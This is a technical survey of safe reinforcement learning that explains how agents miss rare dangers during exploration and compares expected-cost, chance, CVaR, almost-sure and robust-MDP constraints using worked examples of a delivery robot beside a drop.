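# Safe reinforcement learning in stochastic environments and the exploration of rare risks

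## How chance and opponents expose a learner to danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program (the agent, or learner) observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and then faces a new state. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents whose mistakes can do harm beyond a low score, such as a robot that can fall, a helicopter that can crash, or a business program that can bankrupt its company. An agent learns about a danger mainly by running into it, and some dangers are so rare that a long and successful training period may contain none of them.

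Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states and actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of arriving in each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy draws the action from a probability distribution. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. The agent's usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return (Silver, Lever and colleagues, 2014, *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*).

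That goal does not mark any state as dangerous. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, specify a set of error states, or unsafe states, in which the agent's control ends with damage to itself, the learning system or something outside. They define the risk of a state under a given policy as the probability that a trajectory from that state ends in an error state. Other definitions limit an expected cost (constrained MDPs) or average over the worst few percent of outcomes (conditional value at risk).

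An agent that begins without a model of its surroundings also has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal on current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. An agent that never explores will keep to the first passable route it finds, even if a better one exists. Two simple methods recur in the literature. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. An R-max agent treats every action it has not yet tried often enough as if that action yielded the highest possible reward, which leads the agent to try it.

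### Three sources of variation

The same agent can do well in one run and badly in another for three reasons. The environment may be stochastic, meaning that the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, because a wheel slips or a gust of wind arrives. The agent may choose some actions at random, as an epsilon-greedy agent does. Or an adversary may control part of what happens and try to make the agent fail. The adversary can be real, like the other player in a game, or imagined for the purpose of analysis. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) mentions an earlier control method in which an imagined adversary picks the transition probabilities from a set of possible ones.

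The source of the danger matters because repetition affects each one differently. Chance events in the environment have a frequency, and more runs give a better estimate of it. The designer controls the agent's own randomness and can switch it off after training. An adversary's behavior may have no stable frequency. If the opponent's play depends only on the current state, it can be included in the transition probabilities, and the agent can treat it as part of the environment. If the opponent reacts to what the agent does, those probabilities change, and a deterministic agent is an easy target because an opponent who has watched it once can predict where it will be next time. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder form of this among agents that learn at the same time without wanting to harm each other. To each agent the environment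 appears to change, and the same policy can earn different rewards as the others adapt.

### What a fixed routine leaves out

If the environment is deterministic, every run starts from the same state, and the policy is deterministic and fixed, then every run is identical. The first action is always the same, so it always leads to the same second state, where the policy again chooses the same action, and so on. A robot that walks ten cells along a ledge in this way collects data on only those ten cells and ten actions, however many times it repeats the walk. Its observations are the same whether the next cell to the left has a floor or a twenty-metre drop.

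*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a standard test bed of Atari games in which the agent always started from the same state and a given sequence of actions always had the same outcome. Agents that memorised a good sequence and ignored what was happening in the game reached state-of-the-art scores. The paper proposes adding chance through "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. A memorised sequence then soon stops matching the state of the game.

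Silver and colleagues note that a deterministic policy generally does not ensure adequate exploration, though it may explore enough if the environment is sufficiently noisy. Physical environments often are. García and Fernández observe that a robot on very irregular ground or in wind cannot complete its task along exactly the same trajectory every time. A gust can push even a deterministic learner one cell to the left, into a danger it did not choose. If the learner survives, it then has data about that cell.

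The argument also depends on the policy being fixed. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, changes while a standard deep learning agent trains on Atari games. A single update changed it in roughly 10% of states. When they asked more than fifty practitioners how many updates such a large change would take, the median answer was 1,000. These changes act as a form of exploration. In many games the agent performed well with no random actions (ε = 0) after a short opening phase of training, but performance often collapsed when it also had to act using a copy of its network that was rarely updated. So even in a nearly deterministic game, a learner in training can encounter a wide range of situations without deliberate randomness, though that range narrows again once training ends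 and the policy stops changing.

None of this guarantees that the learner will see every hazard. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out that an agent which explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t* may miss features of the environment that appear at exponentially growing intervals. Suppose a feature is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. Even over an infinite lifetime, the agent can expect to explore only once while the feature is visible. Reducing exploration more slowly helps with this feature but still fails on rarer ones.

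### A robot beside a drop

A delivery robot, for example, might have a short route that runs beside a drop for 10 steps. At each step, the robot has a 0.0001 chance of slipping and falling, independently of the other steps. Its policy is deterministic, so all of the danger comes from the environment.

A trip is free of falls only if all ten steps are, which has probability 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.999. The chance of a fall on any one trip is therefore about 0.001. (Adding up the ten separate chances gives almost the same answer.)

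Suppose the robot trains for 1,000 trips, or 10,000 steps, and someone puts it back on the path after each fall. About 37% of robots trained this way will finish without falling (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37), and in their data the ledge will look as safe as a corridor. Another 37% will fall exactly once and estimate the risk about right. The remaining 26% will fall two or more times and overestimate it.

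A robot with a 0.001 chance of falling on each trip needs about 3,000 training trips to have a 95% chance of falling at least once. This is because the chance of no falls in *n* trips is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 0.05 when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999. Over a million trips in deployment, the expected number of falls is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000, and robots that did not fall in training fall just as often as the rest.

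Whether the falls should change the robot's behaviour depends on the penalty for falling. Suppose there is also a safe route of 20 steps, and each step carries a penalty of one point. The short route saves 10 points per trip but adds a 0.001 chance of a fall, so the two routes break even when the penalty for a fall is 10/0.001 = 10,000 points. Above that penalty the long route is better, but a learner with no falls in its data would still choose the ledge. A fall is then a rare event in the sense used here, a low-probability outcome whose effect is large enough to change which policy is best.

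The slip is an unlucky outcome of the ordinary step forward, which the robot has already taken thousands of times, so only more steps forward will reveal it. Exploration in the usual sense does not help, because it finds dangers by trying new actions.

### What a clean record is worth

An engineer does not know the true figure of 0.001 and must infer which failure rates are plausible from a record of *n* trips without a fall. If the true rate per trip is *p*, a clean record has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so *n* failure-free trials bound the failure rate at roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

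For the robot on the ledge, whose true rate is 0.1%, the rule works out as follows.

| Trips without a fall | Chance of such a record for this robot | 95% upper bound on the fall rate | Falls per million trips that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 74% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Medicine has long used the same calculation, called the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and explains that regulators require it when a side effect of interest never appeared in a drug's trials. The guide also notes that, because the rule gives an upper limit, it can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody has observed. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews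 of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The same questions apply to robots, because a test log that records only collisions will show zero falls even if the robot fell every week.

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent and that deployment resembles them. A thousand identical runs of a deterministic robot in deterministic surroundings are not independent. They count as one trial, so the 3/1,000 bound does not apply. An adversary violates the second assumption because it may wait until the test is over to act.

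### Chance and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, however well they know the coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary. An engineer with 1,000 clean trips on file faces both kinds, because they don't know the slip probability, and even if they did, they still wouldn't know whether tomorrow's trip will end in a fall.

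Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as missing knowledge depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when the learner sees only one feature of each point but separate when it sees a second. If a robot slips only on wet stone, a moisture sensor lets it predict part of what had looked like chance.

Ignorance about the probability of a common event soon fades. A few hundred tosses are enough to estimate a coin's bias well enough for most purposes, and the remaining uncertainty about the next toss is due to chance. Ignorance about a rare event lasts much longer, because the only direct evidence of its probability is an outcome that hardly ever occurs. After 1,000 trips, the robot's log may show zero, one or two falls, which give estimates of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, so the error in the engineer's estimate depends on chance. The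 difference between chance and ignorance matters in practice because an engineer can weigh a known risk against its benefits, but when the risk is unknown, it is often sensible to wait or investigate.

Exploration has to happen in the right place. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some ignorance survives any amount of further data from the same source, although a single observation from elsewhere would remove it. The proof uses two regions, with all of the training data coming from region A, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, also set by a fair coin flip, determines the outcome in region B and has no influence on region A. After a million samples from region A, the learner is exactly as ignorant about region B as it was at the start, but one sample from region B would remove that ignorance completely. The deterministic robot faces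 the same problem if region A is the ten cells of its path and region B is the cell beside them.

Young also works out what happens when a small share η of the samples falls in region B and the outcomes there are noisy. The ignorance shrinks, but at least a quarter of it remains as long as *n*η is no more than one half, so *n* samples help very little unless η is about 1/*n* or larger. If a gust puts the robot in the neighbouring cell once in 10,000 steps, at least a quarter of the original ignorance about that cell would remain after 500 trips, or 5,000 steps. This figure is only an illustration, because the theorem concerns independent samples and a robot's successive steps are not independent, but the scale is the same as in the fall arithmetic.

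A learner may also fail to notice the gap in its knowledge. A common way to estimate ignorance is to measure how much several networks disagree after learning the same task separately, and some exploration methods send the agent wherever the disagreement is largest. Young shows that under one kind of training the disagreement shrinks to zero without any reduction in ignorance.

### Errors that the agent cannot undo

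So far someone has put the robot back on the path after each fall. Much of the theory of exploration relies on an equivalent of that person. An MDP is ergodic, in the definition of Moldovan and Abbeel, if the agent can reach any state from any other state by following a suitable policy, and the ergodicity assumption is the assumption that the agent's environment has this property. Informally, any mistake can be forgiven eventually. Cohen and colleagues, who prove how little a learner can guarantee without the assumption, say of such environments that "there is no such thing as real danger". (Textbooks also use a stricter definition, which Baumann and colleagues quote: every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state must lead to a single set of states that the agent keeps revisiting.)

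According to Moldovan and Abbeel, researchers tend to present ergodicity as a harmless technical condition, although it rarely holds in practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter cannot try again after a crash. Requiring certainty that the learner can return to earlier states would not help much, because there is nearly always a very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the machine.

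The two simple exploration methods illustrate the assumption's effect. An R-max robot on the ledge assigns the highest reward in its model to stepping over the edge, because it has not tried that action. It will plan a path to the edge, step over, and repeat this until the outcome counts as well known. In an ergodic environment this wastes some time. An epsilon-greedy robot with ε at 0.1 and four directions to choose from steps towards the drop with probability 0.025 at every step, and if it stays beside the edge it goes over on about 22% of its ten-step trips. That is more than 200 times the risk from slipping, and all of it comes from the agent's own random choices. Even after the robot learns that the step is bad, it will keep taking it at random for as long as ε stays at 0.1. García and Fernández likewise object, both for helicopters and for random exploration in general, that the agent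 has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable.

A learner that maximises its average reward per attempt can also underestimate irreversible harm, because that average leaves out the rewards it can no longer earn afterwards. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. Its direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys it, and its safe route takes 20 steps. The average per trip is about 89 points for the direct route and 80 for the safe one, so a learner that maximises this average chooses the direct route. But a robot that always takes that route can expect to make only 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, worth 8,910 points. On the safe route, it would pass that total on its 112th trip and could continue earning.

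This difference does not show up in simulators, because a simulator that restarts after every crash makes the assumption true. Researchers had worried for some years about what happens outside simulators when Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They called it arguably the most studied of the five. Their example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They noted that epsilon-greedy and R-max do nothing to avoid dangerous situations. They thought methods that follow one exploratory plan for longer could do even more harm, because a coherent bad plan may be more insidious than a random bad step.

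Amodei and colleagues also wrote that, in practice, engineers hard-coded the avoidance of known catastrophes. A helicopter that is learning to fly, for instance, might have a fixed routine that takes over and gains altitude whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could write the full list for an agent that runs a power grid. Even in the much smaller case of the ledge, an engineer who has watched 1,000 trips without a slip may well omit the slip from the list.

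## What a safety constraint means when outcomes are random

In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy that starts from a fixed state either reaches an unsafe state or does not, so one run shows whether it is safe. The constraint "the robot must not fall" then has only one meaning. When chance affects the outcome, a robot following the same policy falls on some runs and arrives safely on others. The designer has to decide whether to limit the average damage, the share of runs that go badly, how badly those runs go, or the possibility of a bad run at all. The designer may also want a limit that still holds if the probabilities are somewhat worse than estimated. These choices lead to different constraints, which can favour opposite policies even when they all sound reasonable.

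### Five ways to state the limit

The usual approach gives the agent a cost beside its reward. Taking action *a* in state *s* costs *c*(*s*, *a*), which is zero or positive, and the total cost of a run is

*C* = *c*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*c*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*c*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less, but the examples below use γ = 1, so all costs count equally. Because *C* varies from run to run, a limit *d* on it can take several forms.

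| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost (constrained MDP) | E[*C*] ≤ *d* |
| Chance constraint | P(*C* > *d*) ≤ δ |
| Almost-sure constraint | P(*C* ≤ *d*) = 1 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | CVaR_α(*C*) ≤ *d* |
| Worst case over transition probabilities (robust MDP) | E_*p*[*C*] ≤ *d* for every *p* in a set 𝒫 |

A constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, limits expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this among the most popular formulations. A chance constraint allows runs to break the limit with probability at most δ. If the only cost comes from reaching an error state, a chance constraint limits the probability of ending in one. García and Fernández credit this definition of risk to Geibel and colleagues, but their own method counts a state as risky if it is unlike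 every state in the agent's memory. An almost-sure constraint is a chance constraint with δ set to zero.

CVaR builds on a simpler measure called value at risk. VaR_τ(*C*) is the smallest number *z* for which P(*C* > *z*) ≤ τ, so a run costs more than VaR at 5% in at most one case in twenty. CVaR averages these thresholds over the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α(*C*) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(*C*) dτ

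In a robust MDP, the designer specifies the set 𝒫 of all transition probabilities *p* that seem possible, rather than a single *p*, and requires the policy to do well under the worst *p* in 𝒫. If the objective is the return rather than a cost, the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over 𝒫. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes such a decision maker as neutral towards risk but averse to ambiguity, which means not knowing the odds.

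When the environment and the policy are both deterministic and the transitions are known, *C* is a single number, and all five requirements reduce to *C* ≤ *d*.

### The robot's two routes

The delivery robot from the previous section slips with probability 0.0001 on each of the ten steps beside the drop, or about 0.001 per trip. Suppose the short route now earns 10 points, the safe long route earns 8, and a fall subtracts 1,000. Because these are points rather than costs, the bad cases are the lowest scores.

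| Measure | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | about 9 | 8 | short |
| 5% quantile | 10 | 8 | short |
| 5% CVaR | about −10 | 8 | long |
| Lowest expected return if slips may have probability up to 0.0003 | about 7 | 8 | long |
| Worst possible trip | −990 | 8 | long |

The expected return of the short route is 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 9. The 5% quantile is the score that the robot reaches or beats on at least 95% of trips. The robot falls on only 0.1% of trips, so this score is 10, and it would still be 10 if a fall subtracted a billion points. CVaR is the average score over the worst 5% of trips. Falls make up 0.001/0.05 = 2% of those trips, so CVaR is 0.02 × (−990) + 0.98 × 10 = −10. If each step may carry a slip probability of 0.0003, the chance of a fall rises to about 0.003 and the expected return drops to 10 − 3 = 7.

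Small changes in the settings reverse some of these conclusions. The short route's average over the worst fraction α of trips is 10 − 1/α for any α above 0.001, which equals 8 when α is one half. The long route therefore has the better CVaR at every level between 0.1% and 50%. At lower levels, the short route's average is −990. In the robust comparison, the routes are equally good at a slip probability of 0.0002.

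A designer could also keep the criterion and raise the penalty. If a fall subtracted more than 2,000 points, expected return would favour the long route too. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, object that adjusting costs in this way can quickly become "cost function hacking" and, without care, make the robot behave irrationally. They prefer to express costs in money and choose an attitude to risk separately. A designer who follows this advice decides how much a fall costs and how much weight to give bad outcomes beyond their frequency, and other people can check both decisions.

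### Equal averages and unequal disasters

If one policy incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, and another incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and none in the rest, both have an expected cost of 1. Any limit on expected cost therefore admits both or excludes both. A chance constraint can separate them. For example, a constraint that allows costs above 10 with probability at most 0.0005 admits the first policy, whose cost never exceeds 10, and excludes the second, whose cost exceeds 10 with probability 0.001.

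The result depends on the cost threshold the designer chooses. With δ at 1%, both policies satisfy the constraint. If the designer instead forbids costs above 0.5 in more than 1% of episodes, the steady policy violates the constraint because it exceeds 0.5 in every episode, while the policy with rare disasters satisfies it. CVaR at 5% avoids this reversal because it is 1 for the steady policy and 0.001 × 1,000/0.05 = 20 for the other.

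Limiting the expected cost also limits the probability of disasters to some extent. For any cost that is never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(*C* ≥ *z*) ≤ E[*C*]/*z*. An expected cost of 1 therefore caps the probability of losing 1,000 or more at 0.001, and the second policy reaches that cap exactly. But using the inequality in place of a chance constraint excludes too many policies. To guarantee with the inequality that costs of 10 or more have a probability of at most 0.001, the expected cost would have to be at most 0.01. The steady policy's expected cost is 100 times that limit, although its actual cost never comes close to 10.

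Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, measured this loss in a simulated power grid whose controller could charge, discharge or idle a battery. The chance that accumulated line overload exceeded a threshold had to stay at or below 15%. The best deterministic policy under that constraint earned a return of 4.464. When Lu and Yi instead limited expected overload, using a limit derived from Markov's inequality, the best return was 4.455, even with the true transition probabilities known and random choice among policies allowed.

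That is a difference of about 0.2%, so the stricter limit had little effect once learning was over, but it made learning much harder. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the chance-constrained learner chose the best policy in all 60 trials. The learner with the expected-cost limit could not certify any policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000. However, the grid experiment allowed failure in 15% of runs, so it gives little information about failures that happen once in a million.

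For a single irreversible accident the two criteria coincide. If reaching an unsafe state costs 1 and ends the episode, then *C* is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of an accident. If the agent can stay in an unsafe state or return to it, the expected number of unsafe steps is larger. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

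to show that a limit on the expected count is a conservative replacement for a chance constraint. A robot that spends five steps in a danger zone whenever it enters has an expected count five times its probability of entering, so the replacement can be much too strict.

Researchers accept these drawbacks because expected costs are easy to compute with. The occupancy measure gives the probability that the agent is in each state and takes each action at each step. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so a linear program can find the best policy when the transition probabilities are known. A learner can also subtract λ times the cost from the reward, solve the resulting unconstrained problem, and raise or lower λ until the policy meets the limit. Chance constraints lack this structure, and Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy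 under a discounted chance constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Frequency and severity

A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds the threshold, but not by how much. This is harmless when every failure is equally bad, and Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision. They show the danger in other cases by comparing two controllers. The first costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. Value at risk at 30% is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises it would choose the second, despite the 20% chance of a cost of ten billion.

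The value at risk of combined risks can also exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Suppose an operator tolerates a 0.15% chance of a fall. One robot on the ledge falls with probability 0.1%, so its value at risk is zero. With two such robots, the chance that at least one falls is about 0.2%, and their joint value at risk is 1,000. An operator who checks the robots one at a time would approve both, even though together they exceed the tolerance.

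CVaR avoids both problems, so Majumdar and Pavone recommend it, along with weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. As a precedent in finance, they cite the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which replaced value at risk with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines for assessing market risk. Another popular method in robotics, adding a penalty for variance to the expected cost, can make a robot choose a controller whose cost is never lower than the alternative's. In their example, costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with probability one quarter, score 3.75, while costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 score 3.4375. The second controller gets the lower, better score because its costs vary less.

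CVaR has its own weakness when decisions are made in sequence. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two buildings. In building A, a quarter of trips lose 10 points and the rest gain 10. In building B, every trip scores zero. The designer requires the worst half of trips to average at least zero. Both buildings meet this requirement, since the worst half of trips in A contains equal numbers of losses and gains. Before the toss, however, the worst half of all possible trips consists of the losses in A (an eighth of all trips) and zeros from B, which average −2.5. The job therefore violates the constraint before the toss but satisfies it afterwards, whichever building is selected.

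Majumdar and Pavone describe how to avoid such inconsistencies by applying the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the episode. They concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret. An operator can understand "the average of the worst 5% of trips" and check it against records, but can't do the same with a worst-case average of worst-case averages.

### Drawing lots and keeping accounts

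Under an expected-cost limit, the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose the robot may average at most 0.0005 falls per trip. The short route averages 0.001, which breaks the limit, and the long route averages none. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose a route, it averages 0.0005 falls and its expected return is 8.5, halfway between the two routes' returns of 8 and 9. This is better than always taking the long route, the only single route within the limit. Someone standing below the ledge may still object, because each trip along the short route is as dangerous as before. An almost-sure constraint that allows no falls would rule out the coin toss, because any chance of taking the short route brings a chance of falling.

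*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect in an example with two actions. Going left earns one point, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the episode. If the agent goes left with probability *p* at each step, it does so *p*/(1 − *p*) times on average. Under a limit of *c* on expected damage, the best policy that depends only on the current state is therefore to go left with probability *c*/(1 + *c*).

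With *c* = 5 that probability is 5/6. Damage averages 5, but it exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes, because the chance of going left six times in a row is (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33. In about 2.6% of episodes it reaches 20 or more. An agent that could count its moves would go left five times and then right, earning the same five points on average and never suffering more than five units of damage. An agent that can't count can be certain of staying within five units only by going right at once, which earns nothing.

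The remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state, a technique called state augmentation. The agent starts with a budget *z*₀ = *d* and updates it after every step:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = (*z*ₜ − *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ))/γ

The method divides the remaining budget by γ because later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. The policy chooses each action based on both the state and the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues show that staying within the total budget is equivalent to requiring that the cost of each step not exceed the remaining budget.

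Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, illustrate the need for a budget with two paths that cross inside a hazardous area. A robot can follow either path to the goal and stay within its limit. But if the first path does most of its damage before the crossing and the second does most of its damage after it, a robot that switches from the first to the second suffers both. Which way the robot should go from the crossing therefore depends on how it got there.

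Sootla and colleagues argue that tracking the budget is often crucial under average limits as well as almost-sure ones. This is compatible with Altman's result, cited by Castellano and colleagues, that policies based only on the current state can match the expected return of any other policy under an expected-cost limit, because that result concerns averages rather than single runs. A robot without memory can choose randomly at the crossing, with the right probabilities, and match the average cost of robots that stick to their paths, but some of its runs will still combine the two high-cost halves.

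For a chance constraint, the remaining budget also gives a way to compute the risk. Lu and Yi define *q*(*s*, *b*, *h*) as the probability that an agent in state *s* at step *h*, with budget *b* left, will eventually overspend. If a policy takes action *a* there, then

*q*(*s*, *b*, *h*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *q*(*s*′, *b*′, *h* + 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and *b*′ is the budget after paying for *a*. At the final step, *q* is 1 if the agent has overspent and 0 otherwise, and the computation works backwards from there. Lu and Yi round costs up and budgets down, so that rounding can only overstate the risk. The price is a larger problem, since every state now comes in as many versions as there are budget levels, and several constraints multiply these numbers together.

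A learner does not know the transition probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), so the method draws samples for every state and action to estimate them. It then builds a region of plausible probabilities around each estimate and uses the worst-case probabilities in that region at each step. It accepts a policy only if the resulting estimate of the risk is low enough, and otherwise reports that the problem is unresolved. It uses the same samples to check every candidate policy, including one that the learner picks after looking at the data. Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed, which grows with the inverse square of the safety margin. Their guarantee for this method covers only deterministic policies, and it assumes a known limit on how many next states can follow each action and a planner that can solve the hard optimisation problem.

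### Limits that must hold with certainty

An almost-sure constraint depends on which outcomes are possible and not on how probable they are. Castellano and colleagues make this explicit by computing the smallest damage budget that an agent needs to be certain of staying within its limit:

*k*(*s*, *a*) = max [damage(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + min *k*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The maximum is over every next state *s*′ with nonzero probability, and the minimum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The damage term is 1 if the transition can do damage and 0 if it cannot. The size of a transition probability does not matter as long as it is above zero.

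An almost-sure constraint is strict only if the designer sets a strict budget. A budget of zero falls rules out the short route whether the robot slips once in ten thousand steps or once in a trillion. A budget of one fall per trip allows the short route even if the robot falls on nine trips out of ten, because each trip ends at the first fall.

Detecting that something can happen takes fewer samples than estimating how often it happens. Castellano and colleagues show that if every possible transition has probability at least μ, the learner finds all of them with probability 1 − δ′ after (1/μ) ln(2|*S*|²|*A*|/δ′) samples of each state-action pair, where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. For a small version of the ledge problem, with 20 states, four actions, μ = 0.0001 and 95% confidence, this is about 111,000 samples for each of the 80 pairs. The formula also needs a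 value for μ, and an engineer who sets it at one in ten thousand has no protection against an event that happens once in a million and cannot tell from the data that the value was too high.

The same group studied the learning process in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021). They start with a row of slot machines, some of which can do damage. If the learner discards a machine the first time it does damage, it never discards a safe one. A machine that does damage with probability μₐ on each pull lasts 1/μₐ pulls on average, so the expected number of pulls on unsafe machines is at most the sum of 1/μₐ over those machines. If a machine does damage once in 1,000 pulls, the learner will use it about 1,000 times and suffer damage once. In an MDP, where damage may follow several steps after the action that made it unavoidable,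 the bound on the learning time also grows with that delay.

Tolerating a small risk makes the learner's task harder. Suppose machines that fail at most once in 2,000 pulls are acceptable and those that fail more than once in 1,000 are not. One failure is then not enough to reject a machine, so the learner has to compare how well each rate fits its record. With a 5% chance of wrongly discarding an acceptable machine, the bound on the expected number of pulls before the learner discards a bad one is about 15,500. Zero tolerance is much quicker because one failure is enough. But the learner must still survive that failure, and the researchers acknowledge that unsafe events during training are unavoidable without a model of the environment.

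Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms that limit a total cost usually aim to satisfy the limit once learning has finished, while algorithms that require every step to be safe with probability one typically aim for safety during training as well. They add that formulations requiring safety with probability one usually achieve more safety and less reward.

Taken literally, the requirement can prevent the agent from acting at all. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. If an accident is also possible on the long route, such as a falling ceiling tile, then neither route satisfies a budget of zero, and the constraint gives no reason to prefer the safer one. Designers can avoid this by leaving very unlikely events out of the model, but then safety is certain only in the model. Almost-sure constraints make most sense where engineering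 actually rules out an outcome, for instance with a barrier between the robot and the drop.

### Doubt about the probabilities and the limit

All the figures for the robot so far use its true slip probability. If a learner instead has only data without falls, changing the criterion does not help, because the estimated expected return, quantile and CVaR of the short route are all 10. A learner that estimates which outcomes are possible would also classify the route as free of danger.

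A robust MDP can help because the designer may include probabilities that the data do not rule out. A thousand clean trips amount to 10,000 clean steps, so by the rule of three the slip probability is at most about 3/10,000 = 0.0003 per step, with 95% confidence. The comparison above used this value, which lowered the short route to 7 and made the long one better. The bound shrinks as clean trips accumulate. After 1,500 clean trips, it corresponds to a fall on at most 0.2% of trips, which makes the two routes equally good, and a robot with a longer clean record would take the ledge. The robot therefore needs more evidence under the robust criterion before it may take the risk, while an almost-sure constraint of zero falls permanently forbids the ledge once the model includes slips.

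Much depends on how the designer builds the set 𝒫. In the simplest version, called (*s*, *a*)-rectangular, an imagined adversary picks the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) describes a more general version, *s*-rectangular sets, in which the adversary still treats each state separately but the probabilities for different actions in the same state can be linked. For example, a wet patch makes every movement across it slippery. An algorithm can compute the best randomised policy for these sets in polynomial time.

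Treating states separately makes the computation manageable but the result pessimistic, because the adversary can make all ten steps on the ledge as slippery as the evidence allows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, also covers sets in which at most *K* transitions along any trajectory deviate from the estimate. Suppose the estimated slip probability is 0.0001 and *K* of the ten steps may have 0.0003 instead. The short route's lowest expected return is then about 9 − 0.2*K*, and that route remains the better choice as long as *K* is below 5. As with a damage budget, working out what can still go wrong requires keeping count of the deviations that have already occurred, from 0 to *K*.

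CVaR is also a worst case of this kind. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem showing that CVaR, like every other risk measure that satisfies four basic axioms, equals the expected cost under the worst probabilities in some fixed set. For CVaR at 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it really is. Multiplying the robot's risk of a fall by 20 gives 0.02 and an expected return of 10 − 20 = −10, the figure in the table. The robust calculation multiplied the risk by only 3, so for this decision it corresponds to CVaR at about 33%. The theorem does not help a learner that has seen no falls and so estimates their probability as zero, because multiplying that estimate by 20 does not change it.

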